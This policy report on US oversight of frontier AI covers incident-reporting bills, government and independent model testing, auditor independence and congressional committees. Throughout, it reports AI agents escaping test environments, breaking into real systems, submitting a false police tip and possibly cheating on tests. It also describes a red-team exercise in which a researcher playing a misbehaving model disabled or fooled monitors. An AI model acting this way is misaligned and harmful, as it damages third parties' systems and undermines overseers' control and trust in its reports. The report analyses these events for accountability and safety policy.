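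The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a less prominent bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would probably have worked better here despite its longer deadline of seven days. It would cover any model behaviour that suggests an attempt to get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system. If Commerce had designated OpenAI's research models as covered, the company would have had to report in early June, without any argument over whether it had lost control. It would also have had to report the Medicare breach by August 19, three weeks before it emailed Australia. The definition of an incident therefore matters more than whether the deadline is three days or seven.

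### The false tip and the smaller cases

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Two months is about 20 times as long as 72 hours, but the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly not have applied, because the model misled the police rather than Anthropic and nobody was hurt. Haiku may not be a frontier model under the bill either, since training a small model may take fewer than 10^26 operations. Leaving this case out of a law on catastrophic risk seems reasonable. A false tip could waste detectives' time or lead them to question an innocent person, but the police needed the warning more than the Commerce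 Department did.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described similar behaviour on other real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had found a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Few of these cases would clearly count as a loss of control on their own. The pattern is more worrying than any single case, and it could go unreported under a law that requires reports only of individual incidents. The quarterly summaries that the FRONTIER Act would require from large developers might reveal the pattern, but only if the developer thought it was relevant to catastrophic risk.

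OpenAI has also published smaller cases. On September 25 it disclosed that its models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some would probably qualify as losses of control, depending on how far the agent got and whether anyone had authorised what it did.

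California's lawsuit alleges many more losses of control, over 80. The two figures may cover different things, but outsiders cannot easily reconcile them because OpenAI decides what to count and what to publish. If OpenAI itself considers all of these events losses of control, the FRONTIER Act would presumably have required it to report each one.

### Reports and investigations

A voluntary report contains only what the company knows and is willing to disclose. After the July attack, several officials wanted more than that. Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked for a briefing on why OpenAI had not identified the activity sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*,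 reported that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs. The company referred him to a conference presentation, its own blog post and outside assessments. Casar called this response "insufficient" in a letter and complained that the company had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over records, and the FRONTIER Act would not let the new Commerce office do so either.

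In aviation, separate bodies do these jobs. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions about causes in damages suits.

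Confidential reporting like aviation's would have been useful at OpenAI in late May, because a worried engineer could have sent a short report without waiting for the company to decide what the event meant. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel lacks the protection from punishment that has made aviation's channel work. Aviation's crash investigations would be harder to copy. A crash is impossible to hide and leaves wreckage, but the only evidence of an AI incident may be logs on the developer's computers. An AI investigator would need the power to demand those logs, and rules that require companies to keep them.

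Moran's bill would let Commerce issue subpoenas, but only to check whether companies had obeyed the reporting law. That purpose is narrower than the NTSB's, which is to find out why an accident happened.

In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a version of the NTSB for cybersecurity, which brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents. The board had no subpoena power, yet its 2024 review of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was surprisingly tough. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got in and later admitted to the board that it was inaccurate. The company corrected its public statement only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. An official body that keeps asking questions can evidently get more from a company than the company first volunteers.

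But the board was created by an executive order rather than a statute. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The NTSB has lasted since 1967 because Congress established it by law. A president might still be able to replace the members of a statutory AI board, but could not lawfully abolish the board without Congress.

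### Would a duty make companies less open?

Companies disclosed a great deal in 2026 that no law required them to. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. OpenAI published a full technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. Public Citizen had asked in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, published by Tech Policy Press, what happened between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. OpenAI's August account at least partly answers that question, reporting that the agents spent those days breaking further into the company's own network.

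A badly designed reporting duty could discourage this kind of openness. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old runs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never looked would rarely owe a report, while one that looked carefully could face fines of up to $1 million a day if it reported late. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the reports, and one of them has already sued OpenAI. Companies' lawyers would therefore have good reason to limit searches and keep reports short.

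Moran's bill deals with this by barring courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. They could still punish a breach of the reporting law, respond to a danger, or bring a case based on evidence obtained independently. This protection should probably apply only to prompt and complete reports, as it does in aviation, so that a company could not hide an incident for months and then gain immunity by confessing. Congress would also need to require monitoring, because immunity does not help if a company does not look for incidents.

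The voluntary record is also weaker than the number of disclosures suggests. OpenAI published its account of the July attack after the victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. That episode led OpenAI to search its old runs. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report found that the public version left out examples that made the company's monitoring look weaker. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. The Medicare breach is stronger evidence for this, since OpenAI knew about it for at least four weeks while the affected government did not.

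### Too many reports, or too few details

Vague definitions could also produce a flood of reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not decided which incidents that law requires companies to report.

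Companies could have many cases to report. If a company reviewed two billion runs and an agent got around a restriction in one run in a million, it would have 2,000 cases to consider. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's review did cover billions of runs, and the July bill would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer. It would make more sense to require a report within days when an agent reaches someone else's system or leaves its test environment, and to let companies send the rest in quarterly batches with counts and examples.

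A legal deadline does not guarantee prompt reporting. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, Services Australia notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches it was legally required to report. It took 50 days or more to report 117 of them, or 71%, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Penalties might speed up reporting, but an AI reporting law would need officials who notice when a report is late.

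Some details are too dangerous to publish, especially those that describe an unfixed security flaw. That justifies keeping a report confidential, but not withholding it from the government. The FRONTIER Act, however, may keep too much from the public. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, said the July escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Yet the bill would have sent OpenAI's report through a confidential channel. Starting by January 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly summary of incidents without company names, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

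The public learned far more from voluntary disclosure in 2026 than the bill would guarantee. A better law would require a short public notice once the owners of the affected systems had repaired them. The notice would name the company and describe what its model did without explaining how.

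## Who can test and audit frontier models

Incident reports contain only what a developer has noticed about its own models, so oversight depends heavily on who else can examine them. Outside testers examine what a model can do, and auditors examine how well its developer manages the risks. Most need the developer's consent, but some auditors would have a legal right of access under Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

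| Body | Who pays | How it gets access | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government, $10–15 million a year | Developer's agreement | Tell the developer and other agencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government, roughly $80–90 million a year | Developer's agreement | Tell the developer and British officials |
| METR | Donors; developers supply free use of their models | Developer's agreement | Publish its findings, within agreed limits |
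| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Developer | State law | Report on the developer's controls and compliance |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Developer | Federal law | Refer the model to the Commerce Secretary |

The NSA's classified tests for the White House review also depend on the developer's agreement.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

The Biden administration set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Congress never passed a law establishing the institute or defining its powers. When the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a place to have a model checked and said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

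The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an "era of super intelligence". CAISI then became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12. CAISI is still the more familiar name.

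Five developers have testing agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before release or whether any changed a developer's plans.

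Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on CAISI's test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable days before the June export letter, but that its work had little influence on the decision.

The centre also has little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer also counts a federal loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million, and Transformer's figures imply that the British institute has nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI.

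Like CAISI, the British institute has no regulatory powers and needs the developers' consent, but it seems to achieve more. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's work, since some of its findings could be classified. But it suggests that voluntary testing can be useful if the tester has enough money and its government does not interfere.

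In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban may have had exceptions, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June.

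In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. Being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Publishing the findings would answer much of this criticism, because it is hard to tell whether a reassuring result was shaped by politics while the findings stay secret.

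Two House bills would strengthen the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write it into law, raise its yearly budget to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. These changes would mostly make the present voluntary arrangement more secure. The Great American AI Act, the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the British budget, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

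### How a pre-release test works

A test starts with an agreement on access. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos, METR (2026) could send the model tasks and read its written reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and ran only a few tests of its own, because ten days is too short for much else.

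The testers then look for dangerous abilities. For hacking or AI research, they can give the model a computer and a goal and score what it does. They can't safely let it make a biological weapon, so they measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a related but harmless task with the model's help. On November 24 CAISI published draft guidance on such studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until February 22.

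Uplift studies need many participants. If 12 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 5 of 20 complete it with only a search engine, the measured uplift is 35 percentage points. With groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 64 points, which could mean anything from a slight nuisance to a serious danger.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a criminal might get around the refusal or steal the weights. Testers therefore measure the ability first, then try to break the safeguards.

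Testing without safeguards can cause harm. On August 4 the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Claude models also broke into real systems in four evaluations that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it online. Any law that increases the number of testers should set containment standards for them as well as for developers.

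Finally, the testers write a report. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text.

### What a test can show

A test can prove that a model is able to do a task, but rarely that it is unable to, because a failure may only mean that the testers chose poor instructions or ran out of time. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. The tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged, partly based on information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

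Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, testers who watch 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Once customers start a million runs a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, or cheat to get a higher score. A competent tester's warning therefore deserves much more weight than a finding that the model is safe. Emergency orders that officials would issue after a test found a problem rest on firmer evidence than licences that require a model to pass.

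### METR's review of October 20

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models between February and July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. The most important is probably that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that the company has not noticed. Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if that claim was wrong.

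Four kinds of evidence support the claim. Anthropic thought that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each made hidden misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its analysis of how it had trained the current models each made it only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case only if they do not share a flaw. The tests and the experience with earlier models might share one, because both current and earlier models might have hidden their aims well enough to fool the company.

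*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

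METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mostly for a different reason. It thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The examples missing from the public version also lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

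METR therefore could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and it was not confident that the methods in the report would have detected a higher risk. The shared rating of "low" is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the main reason for it is the models' limited ability, and Anthropic is working hard to build more capable ones. Those models could have the same hidden faults and the same monitoring.

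METR had tested that monitoring earlier in the year, when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) found that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR thought current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors this way because they write out much of their reasoning, but that safeguard depends on models continuing to reason where people can read it.

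### What consent allows

The October review shows that an outside organisation can disagree publicly with a developer that has the power to silence it. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic earlier, concluding that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards.

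Preparing for outside review can itself uncover incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of past tests and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. It found a fourth in August while gathering records to show METR, an outside reviewer. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

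On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with desks and company computers. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article for a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The first results appeared on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying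 that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

As METR's access grew, the public could read less of what it saw. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sensible, since a guide to faster AI research would be dangerous to publish. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust Anthropic to keep giving it access. A government office bound to secrecy could read everything and tell Congress whether it agreed with METR.

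Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, and objects that some of METR's funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic.

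METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that these ties have not made METR obedient, though they could still affect which questions it asks or how politely. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

### Who should pay and choose an auditor

A legal right of access would solve that problem but create a conflict of interest. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and hire its own IVO, which might hesitate to offend a client that could replace it.

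Accounting has a long history of auditors depending on fees from the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Those fees were less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, although they mattered far more to the partners who handled the account. An AI evaluator would depend much more on each client. If only five companies were in the top tier, an independent verification organisation (IVO) that worked for two of them might get half its income from each.

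Congress responded to Enron in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The law stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors. The board's inspectors found that in about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the figure is high for a profession with a century of practice and agreed standards.

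The best evidence for a different system comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to hire their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator on an experiment involving 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors.

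Trahan's November revision, which assigns evaluators to developers, is therefore an improvement. It would work better if evaluators billed a common fund instead of the company they were judging. Rechecking their results would be harder than in Gujarat, where a regulator could measure a chimney's smoke again, because there is no agreed way to measure misalignment.

Licensing would let the Under Secretary refuse evaluators with conflicts of interest or poor security, and a firm with no other line of business would have a strong reason to keep its licence. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the market for evaluators and their independence from the industry. The office could not discipline a bad evaluator, but because it answers to Congress, it could say publicly that the Commerce Department was licensing weak ones.

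### What a careless auditor would risk

Liability gives an auditor another reason to be careful. American courts have often limited it for fear that a single mistake could ruin an auditor. In 1931 New York's highest court would not let a lender sue an accounting firm for mere negligence, because the firm could then owe unlimited sums to people it had never dealt with. Federal securities law is stricter. Investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor over false accounts, and to avoid liability the auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably.

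According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would forbid material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports, but the civil penalties in the section on IVOs apply to violations by developers. State law would probably determine whether someone hurt by a model could sue the evaluator that approved it. Unlimited liability would drive careful evaluators out of the market without compensating many victims, because an organisation of METR's size could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Fines that a firm could pay, plus the loss of its licence for serious negligence, would be more useful.

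### Are there enough qualified people?

There are probably not yet enough specialists for the more ambitious kind of review. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Placing six people inside each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would take 30 of those employees. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors adds to the demand, and developers compete for the same specialists by offering much higher salaries.

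The size of the shortage depends on what the auditors have to do. Established accounting and cybersecurity firms could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its model weights and reported incidents on time. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act mostly consists of such checks. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough, as an IVO would have to, takes people who understand how models behave and how they might deceive a tester. The bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of the work, so a small firm could bring in outside specialists such as biologists.

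Money alone would not solve the harder problem of how to measure risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" may be premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but METR had to decide for itself what evidence would be adequate, and then found that Anthropic did not have it.

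Congress could reasonably require compliance audits soon and treat the first IVO assessments as expert opinions, with the evaluators' doubts stated. Making a model's release depend on an IVO's approval would be a mistake at this stage, because an IVO under commercial pressure could approve a model long before anyone knew how to justify that approval.

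## Whether Congress can write AI law and keep control of an agency

Compulsory audits, incident reports and emergency orders would all need a new federal statute, and Congress has passed very few on AI. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the two years to January 2025, but none that regulated AI developers became law. Bullis found dozens more in the current Congress (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

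### What Congress has passed

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August 3. That was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them. Of the 27 bills in the tracker's section on civil liberties and consumer protection, one was that act, another had passed the Senate, and the other 25 had only been introduced. In June the House also passed a child safety package that includes rules for chatbots.

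None of these measures affects how companies train or test frontier models. Laws on fake nudes and children's chatbots are easier to pass because the victims are easy to identify and both parties want to protect them. Sponsors of a frontier bill have to win votes for preventing a disaster that has not happened and also settle the fight over state laws.

Committee approval has not helped AI bills much. Saxena counted eleven that House committees cleared over the summer, and all were still awaiting floor consideration on September 17. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reports that by the next day the House had left until after the midterms.

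The Senate can pass a bill almost immediately if no senator objects, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. At the end of that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

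John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been working on a separate bill with Senator Cruz. It builds on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar steered through committee in the last Congress. Cruz told Roll Call that his committee was working hard on a possible markup but added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"

That question will matter just as much under Democratic control. In a November letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) said Democrats would hold up to 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto, if everyone voted.

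The annual defence bill may be the best route for AI law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of a defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. But party leaders negotiate the final text of defence bills largely in private, and other members get little chance to amend it. Supporters of preemption tried and failed to use this route in late 2025.

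### How committees divide up AI

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a roadmap by the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group led by Chuck Schumer, notes that AI does not fit neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. The main committees divide the work roughly as follows.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and testing at NIST | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
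| Consumer protection and the FTC | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Liability and competition law | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Civilian cybersecurity | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Military use of AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |

A bill that sets up a testing office, changes export controls and lets victims sue could involve at least three committees in each chamber. In the House, the Speaker sends such a bill to a main committee and often to others, and any of them can slow it down. Sponsors can avoid some of this delay by writing a narrower bill, but it may leave out powers the testing office needs.

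Schumer's group held nine forums with company leaders, researchers and campaigners in 2023. It left the legislation to the committees, and no law on frontier AI followed.

Congress has found it very hard to simplify this system even after a disaster. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and urged Congress to have one committee in each chamber oversee it. Congress largely ignored the advice, because dozens of chairs would have had to give up power.

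### The Office of Technology Assessment and its replacement

Congress also has few technical experts of its own. From 1974 to 1995 it was advised by the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. In its last year it had about 140 permanent employees and a budget of about $22 million, a little under $50 million in today's money.

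Republicans stopped funding the office after they won control of Congress in the 1994 elections. They also cut House committee staff by about a third. Critics thought the office was too slow and duplicated other work, and some conservatives resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. The complaint about speed had some merit, since a major study often took more than a year. If a study of frontier models took that long, developers would have replaced the models by the time it was finished.

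The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team that explains new technologies to Congress and suggests policy options. GAO also audits how agencies use AI. In 2025 it reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year. But GAO mainly examines federal programmes, and it has no general right to inspect a private developer's models or records.

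Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Congress would only need to fund the office again, because it never repealed the law that created it. LawAI has proposed a more ambitious Congressional AI Research Office, where each party would have its own experts alongside a shared nonpartisan staff. Some would have security clearances to examine classified systems. LawAI warns Congress against depending on CAISI for technical advice, because CAISI is part of the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to check.

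Congress would probably not have passed a frontier AI law by now even if it had more experts. The FRONTIER Act is already detailed, and the main obstacles to it are the dispute over state laws and the president's hostility to regulation. LawAI concedes in its proposal that these resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber". Experts would be more useful once a law had passed. If the Commerce Department told Congress that a model was safe enough to release, members would need someone who could read the test results and tell them whether to believe the department.

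### The committees proposed for 2027

Senate Democrats have been debating how to set AI rules quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Several want a new committee but disagree about what it should do.

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, meaning a committee set up for that particular subject. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), his reason was that Congress is struggling to keep pace. John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal on November 19 in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader. Hickenlooper wants the committee to "complement" the existing ones. He also wants senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself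 without human control.

In his reply, Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers to draft bipartisan legislation while the existing committees continued to oversee the industry. Senator Slotkin (2026) wants what sounds like a stronger joint committee, "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law alone, so she presumably means that it could send bills to the full House and Senate. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress also favours a joint committee, as a way to deal with the automation of AI research.

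A committee has much more influence over legislation if it can send bills to the floor. The Senate's intelligence committee has had that power since 1976 and writes much of the law on spy agencies. The House created a select committee on China in 2023 that could investigate and make recommendations, but other committees had to turn its ideas into legislation. An AI committee with only those powers could attract attention and question executives, but it would add a step to the legislative process without removing any existing ones.

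Newsweek reported that Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. A caucus is an informal group of members that can start work without anyone's permission but cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills. This one could still help build a majority, since Beyer and Moran are already sponsoring AI legislation.

A new committee would need members, staff, rules and secure offices before it could do much, and existing chairs would have reason to resist losing work to it. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the Democrats who will take over the existing committees. Waiting for a new committee to write the first frontier law would therefore be a mistake. Existing committees could start with the bills they have, while party leaders set up a joint committee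 to watch how the government carried out the law.

### What the atomic energy committee did

Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1977. It was one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and neither party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. All bills that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the committee, which could send the same text to both chambers. Modern joint committees generally cannot do this.

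The committee also knew a great deal. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Its members and staff could see secrets that most of Congress could not, and some members served long enough to know the subject better than the officials they questioned.

Sometimes this led to real oversight. In 1956 the AEC approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to show it could run safely. The AEC tried to keep their report from the public. The committee's chair, Senator Clinton Anderson, protested, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish its advisers' safety reports and hold public hearings on reactor licences. The Fermi reactor partially melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The committee's hearings in the late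 1950s also drew public attention to radioactive fallout from weapons tests.

But the committee wanted nuclear technology to grow and often pushed the AEC to go faster. Its leaders lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, backed the nuclear navy, and promoted civilian reactors when power companies hesitated. In 1957 the committee backed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. A study the AEC had prepared for the committee estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The cap was 8% of that figure, so victims of such an accident could have gone without most of their compensation.

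The charge that the committee promoted the industry it oversaw is therefore largely fair. Several influential members came from states with large nuclear sites, and the law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Congress split the AEC in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several other committees, creating the kind of fragmentation that Slotkin now wants to overcome.

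An AI committee could easily develop the same bias. States compete for data centres, and a committee that helped bring investment and jobs would be reluctant to slow the industry. Congress could reduce this risk by making the committee responsible only for safety and leaving research funding and data centre subsidies to other committees. Limiting how long members may serve on it would also help, although the committee would lose some expertise when they left.

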